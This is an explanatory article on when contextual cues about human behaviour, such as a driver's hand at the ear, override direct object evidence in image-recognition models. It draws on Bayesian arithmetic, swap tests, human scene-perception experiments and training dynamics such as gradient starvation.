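# When contextual cues about human behaviour override direct evidence in model judgments

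## What does it mean for context to override evidence?

Image-recognition models are computer programs that learn from large collections of labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. A model can recognise an object from its own appearance or from what usually accompanies it, and both usually lead to the same answer.

In a photograph of a driver with one hand at the ear, the hand may hold a phone, or it may be empty because the driver has an itch. A few dark pixels between the fingers are direct evidence on the question. The posture is evidence only because people who drive with a hand at the ear are often on the phone. Police use cameras to make this judgment, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes the case of a Dutch motorist fined 380 euros for scratching his head.

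*Object evidence* is what a viewer can see or measure of the object itself, such as its shape, texture and parts. *Context* is everything else in the input that bears on the judgment, such as the setting, other objects, people and any accompanying text. An *action cue* is context that shows what a person is doing or has done, such as a posture, a grip or a mark left on skin. An *override* occurs when the judgment follows the context even though the object evidence supports a different answer. For example, context overrides object evidence if the model answers "phone" because of the driver's posture when the pixels between the driver's fingers show only skin. An object or action is *congruent* with its context if it fits that context and *incongruent* if it does not.

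Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, express the same division in a formula for vision-language models, which take images together with text and answer in text. When asked whether an object is in a picture, such a model estimates P(a | q, I), the probability of the answer a (yes or no) given the question q and the image I. The image consists of the region where the object is, or would be, and the context around it. They argue that when the region gives only weak evidence, the context tends to determine the answer. This can lead to two kinds of error. In a picture of an office, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 found the computer mouse but failed to report a prominent train (a *miss*). In a picture of a baseball field, it reported a ball that was not there (a *hallucination*).

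### The swap test

A model that reports a phone in an empty hand held to the ear may have relied on the posture, or it may have mistaken a dark cuff for the edge of a phone. One wrong answer is not enough to tell which. In a *swap test*, researchers change the context while keeping the object fixed, or the reverse, and check whether the answer changes. For example, they can move the same empty hand from the ear to the steering wheel. If the answer changes from "phone" to "empty hand", the posture determined the first answer. They can also start with a hand holding a phone at the ear and paint out the phone. If the answer is still "phone", the model did not need the object evidence to give it.

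Xiao and colleagues ran an early test of this sort in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Classifiers were 6 to 22 percentage points less accurate on objects with random backgrounds than on objects with backgrounds typical of their class. Both sets of pictures were composites, which guards against the possibility that traces of editing caused the difference. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that fit them less and less. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew in all 35 models they tested, by about 9 to 19 points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting backgrounds.

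A context can push a judgment without changing it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the push by running a classifier on a picture x and on a copy from which they have removed one cue q:

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

Here z_c is the classifier's raw score for c, the class it assigned to the original picture. If z_c falls when the cue is removed, the classifier was relying on that cue, even if its answer stays the same. For example, the raised hand might increase the score for "phone" in a picture where the phone is plainly visible. The context doesn't override the object evidence in this case, because both support the same answer.

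Action cues are harder to swap than backgrounds because a hand touches and partly covers the object it holds. *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) addresses this problem with 2,652 edited kitchen clips that show either the hand without the object or the object without the hand. The model receives the object's name in advance and must identify the person's action.

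Some comparisons fall slightly short of a swap test. In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues kept 50 pictures and their correct answers fixed but changed the questions, asking, for example, about a vehicle on the baseball field instead of a bat. Four models that had scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions dropped to around 60 on macro F1, which combines misses and false reports. Poor image quality cannot explain the drop, because the images were identical. But the new questions changed the object as well as its fit to the scene, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be hard to spot for reasons unrelated to the setting.

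### Bayes' rule for two cues

A swap test can establish that a model follows the posture, but whether it should depends on probabilities. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. *Bayes' Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) explains that the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive diagnostic test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

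Write s for what the object looks like and a for what the driver is doing. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{phone}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{empty}\mid s,a)} = \frac{P(\text{phone})}{P(\text{empty})} \times \frac{P(s\mid\text{phone})}{P(s\mid\text{empty})} \times \frac{P(a\mid\text{phone})}{P(a\mid\text{empty})}$$

The first factor on the right is the *prior* odds, which describe how common phones are before anyone looks at the picture. The other two are the likelihood ratios of the object evidence and the posture. Multiplying them assumes that the cues are independent given the label. This means that within each group, drivers who hold a phone and drivers with an empty hand, the posture carries no information about how phone-like the object looks.

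Now some invented numbers. Suppose that "phone" and "empty hand" are equally likely, that the object evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and that the posture does so 95% of the time, whichever answer is right. The object evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, in favour of the answer it points to, and the posture has one of 95/5, or 19. When they conflict, the odds for the object's answer are

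$$4 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 17%. The best rule goes with the posture.

Counting pictures gives the same result. Out of 100, both cues are right in 76 and both are wrong in 1. They conflict in the remaining 23, where the posture is right 19 times and the object evidence 4 times, or 17% of the time. A model that always follows the posture therefore gets 95 pictures right, and no way of combining the two cues does better. Using the object evidence as well would never change the model's answer, but it would improve the model's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, since agreement between the cues raises the odds to 76 to 1. If training rewards only correct answers, a model that can already read the posture gains nothing in this example by also using the object evidence.

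The trouble starts when people change what they do.

| Rule | Posture as in training | Posture uninformative | Posture always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the posture | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Follow the object | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column, drivers touch their ears equally often with and without a phone, so the posture gives no information about whether a driver has one. In the right-hand column, the posture is deliberately reversed, so that every phone is away from the ear and every empty hand is at it. The posture is then perfectly informative again, and a model adjusted for the reversal could score 100%, but the old likelihood ratio no longer holds. In less extreme cases, the posture rule keeps its lead until the posture's reliability drops below 80%, so a moderate change in behaviour might lower accuracy by a few points without making the rule the wrong choice.

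A real experiment comes close to the right-hand column. For *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). *Fishr* (2021) lists the proportions. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. A rule that uses only colour would therefore be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues expect any method that only minimises training error to drift towards that rule.

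The right-hand column also describes a benchmark that contains only incongruent pictures. The posture rule is the best available rule in training, but it scores zero on such a benchmark because every picture is a case the rule gets wrong. A low score there proves reliance on context, but not that the reliance was a poor choice for ordinary pictures. Despite its 95% average, the rule misjudges the driver with the itch and every other case of an empty hand at an ear.

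Two of the assumptions may not hold. The first is that half of drivers hold a phone, when the real share is probably much lower. If one driver in a hundred holds a phone, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and even when both cues point to a phone, the probability that there is one is only 43%. The second is that the two cues are independent. This is doubtful because a hand pressed to an ear hides most of what it holds, so the object evidence is weakest when it has to contradict the posture. If the object evidence is right only 60% of the time in that posture, its likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.5. With equal priors again, the probability that a hand at the ear is empty when it looks empty then falls from 17% to 7%.

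### When following context is a mistake

If a better lens makes the object evidence right 99% of the time, its likelihood ratio rises to 99. When the object and the posture conflict, the odds for the object's answer become 99 × (5/95), about 5.2, or a probability of 84%, so the object's answer is now more likely to be correct. A model that still followed the posture would be right 95% of the time, but it would miss four correct answers in every hundred that it could have got from the pixels. Even with the same camera, the best rule varies from picture to picture, because some are sharp and others are blurred.

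Older work on computer vision treated context as a help for this reason. In *Using the Forest to See the Trees*, Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2010) show a black blob that people see as a plate, a phone, a pedestrian or a shoe depending on the scene around it. They combined a car detector, which looked only at small patches, with a prediction from the whole scene of how many cars to expect and at what height in the picture. The combined system gave more weight to faint detections in likely places and less to confident detections in unlikely ones. It was much better than the detector alone at detecting whether a picture contained a car, but it mistook boats for cars when it mistook the scene for a street. It could also reject a real object that was out of place, unless the local signal was strong enough to outweigh the scene, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

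So a model can be right to let context override direct evidence, even when the particular answer turns out wrong. Following context becomes an error when the cue's reliability has changed since training, or when the object evidence is clear and the model ignores it. Showing the first kind of error requires studying the people or scenes the model is now used on, while showing the second requires establishing that the model could recognize the object at all.

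Bersch and colleagues looked for ignored evidence in a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches and then pools information from them. In some of its wrong answers, many patches supported the correct object but the pooled answer was still wrong. But most of the decline on ill-fitting backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches supported the object, so ignored evidence seems to be the smaller part of the problem, at least in that model. Bersch and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers lose 12 to 16 points when the object stands on a blank or noisy background, so a model that disregarded context would probably do worse on everyday photographs.

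### Context in the picture and knowledge in the model

A model may also go against the object evidence because of general knowledge, such as that strawberries are red. This knowledge is not context, because it is not in the input. In Bayes' rule, it belongs in the prior odds, whereas the posture contributes a likelihood ratio. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Li and colleagues speak of "contextual priors", which makes sense if one first multiplies the prior odds by the context's likelihood ratio, then uses the product as the prior odds when weighing the object evidence.

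*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) tested the stored knowledge of three vision-language models by recolouring familiar objects, such as making a strawberry blue. The original photographs had white backgrounds, so the setting gave few clues. When asked what colour "this" strawberry is, the models were right more than 80% of the time. When asked what colour "most" strawberries are, they were right only 38 to 47% of the time with the recoloured picture in view, against 84 to 87% with a normal one. The evidence from the object displaced the models' stored knowledge even though the question called for that knowledge.

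Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, report the opposite failure. Shown a peacock with three legs, models often answer that it has two. Only the number of legs had changed in the picture, so the scene cannot explain the error. The error also does not necessarily mean that the model could not count. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the largest model tested gained 27 points on pictures that contradict stored knowledge, compared with about 3 on pictures that agree with it. The result may differ from the strawberry result partly because a colour fills the whole object, while a third leg is a small detail and therefore weaker evidence, but these experiments did not compare the two under the same conditions.

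In the driver example, changing parts of the picture in turn can help to separate the possible sources of the error. If the model answers "phone" when the driver's empty hand is at the ear, and still does when the hand rests on the wheel, the posture cannot be the whole explanation. The car might be, and replacing it with a kitchen would test that. If the model still answers "phone", the more likely causes are a prior that sets the probability of phones too high or a *response bias*, a tendency to give one answer more readily whatever the picture contains.

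## How do people use scenes and other people's actions to recognise objects?

People recognise an object more accurately when it appears where they expect it. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns whether the setting changes how well people see the object or only makes them more likely to give the answer that fits. The same question arises with the driver's phone.

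In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed students a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, then very briefly a drawing of an object to name. The object fit the scene (a loaf of bread), did not fit it (a drum), or did not fit it but looked like something that would (a mailbox shaped like a loaf). On some trials there was no scene. ShortCutsTV (2017), a publisher of teaching material, reports that the 64 students whose data Palmer kept named 83% of objects correctly after a fitting scene and 63% after no scene. After a scene that did not fit, they named 49% correctly, or 40% if the object resembled something that belonged there.

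Bayes' rule predicts the difficulty with the mailbox. A loaf and a mailbox are about equally likely to look like a rounded box at a glimpse, so the object evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the kitchen determines the judgment. But the experiment does not show that the kitchen made loaves easier to see, because a student who saw only a blur could have guessed "loaf" and been right.

In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed people objects inside scenes. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second eye movement. A pattern of random lines (a *mask*) then replaced the drawing, with a dot marking one position, and the student said whether the named object had been at that position. The hydrant might stand on a pavement as usual, or it might be in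 a kitchen, on top of a mailbox, floating in the air or bigger than a building.

The students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke one or more of these regularities. The more regularities an object broke, the more often they missed it. The only exception was objects with the background drawn through them, which they detected about as well as normal ones. An oddity such as a floating sofa did not make a normal hydrant in the same street harder to detect. So apparently the students had understood what kind of scene it was, and the odd object was hard to detect because of its relation to that scene.

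### Sensitivity and response bias

Misses alone can't establish that people saw the odd objects less well, since anyone who says "no" more often will miss more objects. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by comparing *hits*, where the viewer says "yes" and the object is there, with *false alarms*, where the viewer says "yes" and it is not. The usual measure of *sensitivity*, the ability to tell the cases apart, is

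$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A viewer who says "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there has a d′ of 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer looks for a sofa in pictures of living rooms and of streets.

| Setting | "Yes" when the sofa is there | "Yes" when it is not | d′ | d′ with averaged false alarms |
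|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Street | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.78 |

The viewer says "yes" 20 percentage points more often in living rooms, whether or not there is a sofa. This is response bias, and sensitivity (d′) is the same in both settings. But if a researcher averages the two false alarm rates and uses the result, 30%, for both settings, the viewer seems better at telling whether a sofa is there when the scene is a living room.

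Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that this had happened in the 1982 experiment, where d′ fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 0.54 for objects with three violations. Davenport (2005) explains in *Context in Object and Scene Perception* that students gave more false alarms when the name suited the scene ("sofa", living room) than when it did not ("sofa", street), but Biederman and colleagues had averaged the two false-alarm rates. When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment, they found an advantage for objects that suited the scene if they averaged the rates, but not if they kept them separate.

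They then tried a test that this bias could not affect. Viewers saw a scene and then chose which of two objects had been in it. Either both objects suited the scene or neither did, so knowing that the scene was, say, a kitchen did not help them choose. Again, viewers did no better with objects that suited the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects independently of the scene, and that the scene affects only how they decide to answer.

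In 1982, Biederman and colleagues had considered a simpler bias, in which students said "no" whenever something looked odd. This bias should have led to fewer false alarms when the object at the dot was out of place, but the false alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points higher. That result does not answer Hollingworth and Henderson's later objection, because the bias they described depends on the name the student had read, and the 1982 comparison grouped trials by the object at the dot.

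Another of the 1982 results is harder for the objection to explain. A hydrant on top of a mailbox was about as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen. A preference for names that suit the scene would not make the hydrant on the mailbox harder to detect, because "fire hydrant" suits a street wherever the hydrant stands. However, the students saw the dot before they answered, and a hydrant is unlikely to be just above a mailbox, so they may also have been guessing from the position.

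This kind of bias is mostly sensible outside the laboratory, since sofas are more common in living rooms than in streets. In the 1982 experiment, however, a name that fitted the scene was no more likely to be right, because the name was improbable for the scene on 30% of trials whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". Students who said "yes" more readily to a fitting name were applying a likelihood ratio from everyday life, when its true value in the experiment was 1. A model makes a similar mistake if it keeps relying on a driver's posture after drivers have changed their habits.

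### Naming an object after one glance

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter responded to Hollingworth and Henderson in 2004 with a task that never showed viewers a list of names. They pasted objects into colour photographs, such as a zebra on an African plain and a sofa in a living room, and then swapped the objects. Twelve volunteers saw each of 28 pictures once, for 80 milliseconds followed by a mask, and typed what the object was. Davenport reports that the volunteers named 82% of the objects that fit their scenes and 68% of those that did not.

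Davenport and Potter could detect guessing because they had exchanged the objects between pictures. Viewers who recognised only the living room and guessed would type "sofa", which is correct for one version of the picture and wrong for the other. This happened in one of 168 incongruent trials, and Davenport and Potter still took a point off the congruent score for it. More often, viewers left the answer blank, gave an answer that was too general, or named something that looked similar. So the wrong setting often stopped people from naming the zebra (a miss, in the terms used for models) but almost never made them report the sofa (an override).

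Objects also affected how well people recognised settings. When other volunteers had to name the setting and could ignore the object, they got 70% right when the object fit the setting and 54% when it did not.

Davenport gives several reasons why Hollingworth and Henderson might have missed a real effect. Their study used line drawings and showed the same objects and scenes repeatedly. Whenever a scene contained an incongruent object, they tested that object, so viewers could have learned to look for it. These are fair doubts, but Davenport and Potter changed the pictures, the repetition and the task at once, so we cannot tell from their result which change mattered.

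A sandcastle in their photographs shares its colour and texture with the sand on a beach but not with a football field, so this visual similarity, rather than the meaning of the scene, might have made the difference. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The Influence of Scene Context on Object Recognition Is Independent of Attentional Focus*, first repeated the experiment with the original pictures and 12 participants answering in Italian, who scored 77.4% on congruent objects and 56.0% on incongruent ones. They then made new greyscale pictures with objects matched for shape, such as a street lamp and a living-room lamp that each appeared in a street and in a living room. A gap of 13 points remained (63.0% against 49.7%), down from 21. Matching the shapes leaves some room for guessing, since a person who made out only "a lamp" in a street could say "street lamp" and be right.

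Munneke and colleagues also tested whether the scene influences people only because they look at it while searching for the object. In one experiment, a small cross marked in advance where the object would appear, and it was correct on two trials out of three. People named about 60% of objects when the cross was right and 39% when it was wrong, which shows that they used it. In another experiment, a red rectangle appeared around the object on half the trials. Across both experiments, with 32 participants in total, accuracy was 54.3% for congruent objects and 47.6% for incongruent ones, and knowing the location made no detectable difference to this gap. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a modest difference. Still, the background clearly influenced people even when their attention was directed to the object.

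Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020), in *Reciprocal Semantic Predictions Drive Categorization of Scene Contexts and Objects*, showed people an object and a scene at the same moment in separate pictures, such as a cow and a mountain, and asked them to name both. Accuracy over both pictures was 65% for pairs that belong together and 52% for pairs that do not. With the object inside the scene, the figures had been 65% and 46%. An explanation based on how easily the object stands out from its background would not predict this advantage when the pictures are separate. Wrong answers that fitted the other picture made up about 3% of trials on average, and removing them left the results much the same.

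| Experiment | Congruent | Incongruent | Object without a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, scene shown before the object | 83% | 49% (40% for lookalikes) | 63% |
| Davenport and Potter, object in a colour photograph | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Munneke and colleagues, same photographs, in Italian | 77% | 56% | not tested |
| Munneke and colleagues, greyscale and matched shapes | 63% | 50% | not tested |

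The right-hand column shows that people recognised objects better with a fitting scene than with no scene in Palmer's experiment, but worse in Davenport and Potter's. The way the scenes were presented may explain the difference. Palmer's students always saw the object by itself, with any scene shown beforehand. In a photograph, the background surrounds the object and can make its outline harder to pick out. Davenport suggests that isolated objects did so well because they had a clear contour on a white page. A setting therefore supplies both information and clutter, and the clutter can hinder recognition more than the information helps.

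Leroy and colleagues think that context acts when people match what they have seen to something they know. A farm makes "cow" and "pig" more available, so people need less visual detail to settle on one of them. This complicates the dispute over bias. Needing less evidence before accepting an answer is a kind of bias, but on this account it operates while people are recognising the object, and they may not be aware that they are guessing.

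### Which parts of a scene matter

A kitchen contains related objects, a typical layout and typical materials, and researchers have tested whether each affects object recognition. Davenport (2007) pasted two objects into a scene and found that people named them more accurately when they came from the same kind of setting, whether or not either suited the background. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The Role of Contextual Materials in Object Recognition*, describe earlier experiments on layout. People named objects better after seeing a texture that preserved the layout of a fitting scene but contained no recognisable objects, and worse when researchers cut a scene into squares and shuffled them.

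To test the role of materials, Lauer and colleagues placed objects such as a perfume bottle or a pine cone on a photograph of a bathroom, a close-up of bathroom tiles, or a scrambled version of the tiles that kept only the colours. Objects that fit the setting had a clear advantage on the scenes. On the materials the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.058). On the scrambled images there was no advantage, so colour alone was not enough to produce one.

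They also used the scrambled images as a baseline to test whether a fitting scene helps or a wrong one hurts. People recognised incongruent objects less well on scenes than on scrambled images, but did not recognise congruent objects significantly better. The difference between fitting and wrong scenes in this experiment therefore came mostly from the wrong scenes making recognition worse. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that fitting scenes helped and wrong ones hurt, and Palmer's students gained 20 points from a fitting scene, so the result may depend on the pictures and the baseline.

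In a second experiment, Lauer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 300 to 400 milliseconds after an object appeared, the signal was more negative for incongruent objects than for congruent ones. The same happens when a sentence ends in a word that makes no sense. Tiles alone produced about as large a difference as a whole bathroom. The brain evidently registers the mismatch between a pine cone and tiles, even though the tiles had little effect on whether people could name the pine cone.

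### When a fitting scene makes an object harder to see

*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* (Spaak, Peelen and de Lange, 2022) found that people were worse at perceiving objects that fit their scene, contrary to most of this work. The study was motivated by predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its own input and responds mainly where the prediction fails. An expected object produces little error, so it might get less processing than a surprising one. In two online experiments with 300 participants in total, people did worse with congruent objects both when they had to detect a change as fast as possible and when they had to tell objects apart in a task designed to exclude response bias. The impairment also varied with how well other people judged the objects to fit their scenes.

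The viewer's task may matter. *Crossmodal Semantic Congruence Interacts with Object Contextual Consistency in Complex Visual Scenes* cites experiments in which Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues found that people detected out-of-place objects better but identified them less well. An octopus in a farmyard stands out, and a viewer can notice it without knowing what it is. This distinction doesn't obviously explain the second experiment by Spaak and colleagues, which measured how accurately people told objects apart.

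It may be more useful to separate tasks by whether people have to think of a name. Scenes help when people have to name the object themselves. The help disappeared when Hollingworth and Henderson supplied two equally plausible answers, and when Spaak and colleagues removed response bias, people did worse on objects that fitted the scene. This may be because a fitting scene reduces the number of possible answers without making the object any clearer. None of these experiments compared the tasks on the same pictures, so this explanation is a guess.

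### Actions and grips

Settings also affect how people recognise actions. In *Squeezing Lemons in the Bathroom* (2012), Moritz Wurm and Ricarda Schubotz showed people videos of everyday actions in a room where they usually happen, in one where they usually don't, or against a neutral background. People took longer to recognise an action in the wrong room. For these easily recognised actions, the right room gave no advantage over the neutral background.

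The driver's posture is a different kind of cue, because we have to use an action to recognise an object. Hannah Helbig and colleagues tested such a cue in *Action Observation Can Prime Visual Object Recognition* (2010). They filmed hands using an object, then removed the object so that only the moving hands remained. After watching the film, people briefly saw a picture of an object and then a word, and said whether the word named the object. They were more accurate when the pictured object is used with a movement similar to the one in the film, so seeing an action can help people recognise an object.

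A movement also involves a grip, and either might help people recognise an object. In *Disentangling the Contributions of Grasp and Action Representations in the Recognition of Manipulable Objects* (2012), Nicolas McNair and Irina Harris showed people one tool and then another, and varied separately whether the two tools require the same grip and whether people move them in the same way. People named the second tool more accurately if it required the same grip as the first, but a shared movement made no difference. This is one reason to treat the shape of a hand as evidence of what it is holding. For example, a hand shaped to hold something narrow and flat fits a phone better than it fits an apple.

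People hold the same object differently depending on what they intend to do with it. In *One Hand, Two Objects* (2012), Anna Borghi and colleagues showed people pairs of objects and asked whether the two were related. In some pictures a hand gripped one of the objects as if to use it, and in others as if to move it. For objects that people use together, such as a knife and butter, responses were slowest when the hand had the grip for moving. For objects that only tend to be found in the same place, such as a knife and a coffee mug, the grip for using slowed people down. A grip that doesn't match how the objects are related therefore interferes with judgments about them, even when they are in plain view. But the grip slowed people's judgments about how the objects relate, which doesn't show that a misleading grip makes people see the wrong object.

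None of these experiments tests the driver's problem directly. In Helbig's, the hands appeared before the object, and participants never had to weigh one against the other to answer the same question. A closer test would show people a hand posed as if holding a particular object, but empty or holding something else, and ask them what it holds.

### Weapons and tools

In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Keith Payne showed people the face of a Black or a white man, then a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, and asked them what the object was. The cue was the man's race rather than an action. Each kind of face came before guns and tools equally often, so the faces carried no information about the right answer.

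When people could take their time, they made few errors, but they identified guns faster after Black faces than after white ones. In a second experiment, they had to answer within half a second, and they mistook tools for guns more often after Black faces than after white ones.

Payne analysed the errors with a method called process dissociation. It assumes that with probability C a person answers on the basis of the object, and is then right. Otherwise the person falls back on a tendency to answer "gun", which has probability A:

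$$P(\text{says gun} \mid \text{gun}) = C + (1-C)A$$

$$P(\text{says gun} \mid \text{tool}) = (1-C)A$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people call 80% of the guns and 40% of the tools "gun" after Black faces, and 70% of the guns and 30% of the tools "gun" after white faces. C is 0.40 in both cases, so people tell guns from tools equally well. But A is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, after Black faces and 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, after white faces.

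Payne's results fit this pattern. The face changed A but not C, and the deadline lowered C but not A. Haste made people rely on the object less often, so the same tendency determined more of their answers, even though they had not become more prejudiced.

This makes the effect a response bias, but people may still have misperceived the tool. If a face made every object, gun or tool, look slightly more like a gun, A would also rise while C stayed the same. Payne, Yujiro Shimizu and Larry Jacoby examined this in *Mental Control and Visual Illusions* (2005) by letting people answer a second time without the deadline. People could usually correct their mistakes, so they had seen enough to know what the object was. This suggests that most of the errors came from answering too soon and few from an illusion.

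The exact values of A and C deserve some caution because they depend on the method's assumptions, above all that the tendency to say "gun" is independent of whether the person succeeds in using the object to decide. The change in the answers does not depend on these assumptions. An officer who shoots within half a second acts on the first answer, even if the second would have been correct.

### Clear views, poor views and ordinary viewing

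People rely on context more when the object is hard to see. In *Does Object View Influence the Scene Consistency Effect?* (2015), people named objects seen from a typical angle or from an awkward one that hides their usual shape, and a fitting background helped more with the awkward views. Wurm and Schubotz found something similar for actions in *What's She Doing in the Kitchen?* (2017). They pixelated the area around the hands and the object in videos of actions, leaving the room visible. People recognised more of these actions in a fitting room than against a neutral background, but the fitting room did not help when the videos were clear.

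*How Context Changes the Neural Basis of Perception and Language* (Willems and Peelen, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment in which Talia Brandman and Marius Peelen degraded pictures of objects until people could not recognise them alone but could still easily recognise them in their scenes. Brain scans showed that activity in object-selective areas carried more information about an object's category when the object appeared in its scene than the sum of the information from the object alone and the scene alone. The activity patterns also resembled those for clear pictures of the same kind of object. So the scene affected processing in the visual system itself, which is difficult to explain if context influences only the final choice of an answer. But the added information did not necessarily come from the object. A blurred shape on a road may produce a car-like pattern because roads usually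 have cars on them.

When people can see an object clearly, context mostly affects how much work it takes to recognise it. In *Semantic Object Processing Is Modulated by Prior Scene Context* (2023), Krugliak, Draschkow and colleagues reanalysed scalp recordings from 40 people who saw a scene for about a second, then an object in it for two seconds. They looked for when brain activity began to reflect what kind of thing the object was, for example whether it has wheels or is edible. This seemed to happen after about 150 milliseconds whether or not the object belonged in the scene, although the signal for objects that belonged was too weak to be statistically significant. The signal lasted longer for objects that didn't belong. People also look longer at out-of-place objects when they can move their eyes freely. Davenport points out that this need not mean the objects are hard to identify,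 because people may already know they are looking at an octopus and be wondering what it is doing on a farm.

Most of the errors in this section come from displays of 80 to 150 milliseconds. A single glance between eye movements lasts about 300 milliseconds, and in ordinary life people can usually look again. This suggests that the experiments overstate how often context misleads people who have time to look. The experiments also contain far more conflict than ordinary scenes do. For example, half of Davenport and Potter's pictures were incongruent.

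But visual evidence is often poor in ordinary viewing too, because people see only a small part of the world sharply at any moment. *Context Mitigates Crowding* tested recognition in the blurred edge of vision with real photographs, and found that people did worse when the object was cut out of its background than when it was left in place. Context alone, with the object hidden, was as informative as the object alone. Davenport and Potter had found the opposite effect of removing the background for objects near the centre of the picture, where accuracy was 91% for isolated objects. Willems and Peelen argue that removing context from an experiment can change the process under study, so results with isolated objects may be a poor guide to how people see in everyday settings.

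People can also make errors after long exposure, at least once they have to rely on memory. In a 1981 experiment that ShortCutsTV describes, William Brewer and James Treyens asked people to wait in a room they called an office, then took them to another room and asked what they had seen. People tended to remember the desk and chair and to forget the picnic hamper and skull. Almost a third remembered books, although there were none in the room.

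## How do models learn to rely on settings and on what people are doing?

An image classifier usually learns from labelled pictures. The label "phone" does not indicate which part of the picture shows the phone, so a model can learn to predict the label from the phone, a car, a raised hand or any combination of them. Training reduces the model's average error over the whole collection, and anything that predicts the labels helps reduce that error.

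The simplest case is a model with one weight for each cue. Let y be +1 for a picture with a phone and −1 for one with an empty hand, and let x be +1 if a cue points to a phone and −1 if it does not. The model multiplies each cue by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, then repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that makes the right answers more probable. The change to the weight of cue k is proportional to

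$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,y_i\,x_{ik}$$

where N is the number of pictures and p_i is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer for picture i. The product of y and x is +1 when the cue agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. At the start every p_i is one half, so any cue that is right more than half the time gains weight. A posture that is right in 95% of pictures gets a push of 0.45, and object evidence that is always right gets 0.5. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a phone from a habit of people who have phones.

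An early example comes from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google started with random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a high score to a chosen label. For "dumbbell", the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The pictures show that arms went with a high score for "dumbbell", but they don't show that the network would label an arm alone as a dumbbell.

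Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) built a classifier that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so they could see which patches determined the answer. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these were often patches showing fingers against a greenish background. Fingers predicted the label because anglers tend to pose holding up their catch. This network could not use the shape of the whole fish, so it probably depended on fingers more than an ordinary network would.

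### Why rare disagreements teach the model so little

The model can learn whether the posture or the object defines the label only from pictures in which the two disagree. In the formula, each picture counts in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the model learns the posture first, and the posture is right in 95 pictures out of 100. The model then gives the posture's answer a probability of about 95%. Each of the 95 agreeing pictures counts for 0.05 and each of the 5 others for 0.95, so each group adds up to 4.75.

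The two groups' contributions to the posture's weight cancel, so that weight stops growing. Their contributions to the object's weight add up to 9.5, compared with 50 from the same hundred pictures at the start of training. Learning the posture has therefore removed 81% of the push to learn the object, even though the object evidence is always right.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for the effect in which common features leave little training signal for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves for a simplified network that making one feature stronger can reduce the network's response to another. In one of the paper's examples, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. It learned a curved boundary when only a curve could separate them. When the groups were shifted slightly so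 that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

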